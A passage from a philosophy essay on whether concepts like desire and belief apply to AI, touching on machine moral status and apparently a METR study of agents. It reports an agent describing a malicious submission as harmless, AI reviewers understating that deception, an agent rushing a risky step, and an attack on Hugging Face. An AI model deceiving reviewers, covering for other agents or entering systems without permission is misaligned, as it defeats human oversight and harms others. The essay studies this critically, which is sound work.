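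If some of an agent's conduct fell outside all human concepts, people might still notice its effects, such as a record that changed for no apparent reason. The most worrying cases would be those whose effects appeared only after testing ended.

Tests can also fail in a more ordinary way, when a human category fits but nobody applies it. One of the agents gave a malicious submission a harmless-sounding description. METR considered this straightforwardly deceptive, but the AI agent that reviewed it for METR didn't make the deception clear. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. METR's findings include clearer examples of this kind of failure than of conduct that no human concept fits.

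### Whether moral status depends on desires

A being has *moral status* if it matters, for its own sake, how others treat it. One might think that this requires desires, because a being that wants nothing can't be frustrated or satisfied. Parochialism would then seem to settle the question about machines:

1. Only beings with desires have moral status.
2. Only humans, and perhaps creatures very like them, have desires.
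3. So no machine that is unlike humans has moral status.

If global eliminativism is true, nothing has desires, and the first step then implies that nothing has moral status, not even people. Hardly any eliminativist would accept this. Eliminativists will say instead that torturing people is wrong because of something people really have, so they should reject the first step. But then they have to explain what that is and whether machines could have it too.

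Suppose a machine has a state that does everything a desire does, but a parochialist refuses to call it a desire. If her only reason is that people developed the word to describe one another, that gives her no guidance on how to treat the machine. If her reason is that desire involves feeling and the machine feels nothing, this may well be relevant. But then the absence of feeling is what matters, and she would need evidence for it.

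Grzankowski and colleagues recommend more caution about ascribing consciousness to language models than about ascribing beliefs and desires. So some machines could turn out to have desires but no experiences. None of the three views about the range of human concepts settles the ethical question of whether it would be wrong to frustrate such desires.

The successor concepts don't settle whether a machine can suffer either, though finding out what it is aiming at may teach us a lot about how dangerous it is. A thermostat has a goal in Chalmers's sense, and nobody thinks it is wrong to keep the thermostat from reaching that goal by opening a window. Chalmers thinks researchers could also try to log a system's conscious states, but that this would be harder because they might first need a scientific theory of how consciousness arises.

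A different kind of parochialism could be more troublesome for ethics. Schwitzgebel suggests in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* (2026) that some conscious beings might lack two features of human experience. A person's experiences at any moment seem to belong together, and she seems to be either definitely conscious or definitely not. A machine's experiences might be only partly unified if it shared information among only some of its parts, or the machine might be a borderline case of consciousness. It could then be impossible to say how many conscious beings there were in a group of agents running on the same model, but most moral thinking assumes that we can count the individuals whose interests are at stake.

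### Mistakes in both directions

Using human words for machines can mislead people into expecting the rest of human psychology as well. A developer who took the ethical doubts of METR's agents for a conscience would have expected more restraint than the agents showed. She could make similar mistakes about their abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that AI systems combine skills and deficits in patterns unfamiliar to anyone used mainly to typical humans, so it is a mistake to place them on a single scale from less to more intelligent. METR's agents coordinated projects involving hundreds of participants, yet one that proposed a risky step gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Someone who knew only about the 40 seconds might have concluded that the agents couldn't organise anything.

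Refusing to use the words also has drawbacks. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts a talk about how language models make medical decisions. The speaker wanted to infer the models' values from their reported beliefs and their decisions, but an audience member objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that the models' beliefs helped in inferring their values, and that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

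The speaker could have avoided the argument by saying "reported probabilities". But giving up the distinction between what a model expects and what it values would be a serious loss. If a model recommends against an operation, it may have overestimated the risk, or it may have estimated the risk correctly and given too little weight to the benefit. As with the program that chose between tomatoes and lettuce, we can't tell which from a single choice. An engineer who wants to correct the recommendation needs to know, because better information about the risk would help only if the model had overestimated it.

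It seems that we can describe the danger machines pose in terms of effects, without settling whether they have beliefs. The attack on Hugging Face would have done the same damage whether or not the agents wanted anything. A company needs no theory of mind to forbid its systems to enter other people's computers without permission, or to check whether they have done so. If this is right, neither eliminativism nor parochialism is a reason to worry less about what machines might do.

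But people also need to know what a machine would do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. A builder can stop water coming through a crack in a wall by sealing the crack, but a burglar who finds a window locked may try the back door. To decide how to protect a building, one has to know which kind of problem it has, and the damage so far may not show this.

Someone who dislikes talk of beliefs can also describe this difference in terms of effects. She can say that if engineers block one route to a certain result, the system will try others, choosing among them according to its information, even if that information is wrong. This describes the danger well without using the word "desire". It is also very close to what Chalmers means by a goal, and a universalist would say that she has described a desire. She loses little by avoiding the word, provided that she still checks the other routes.
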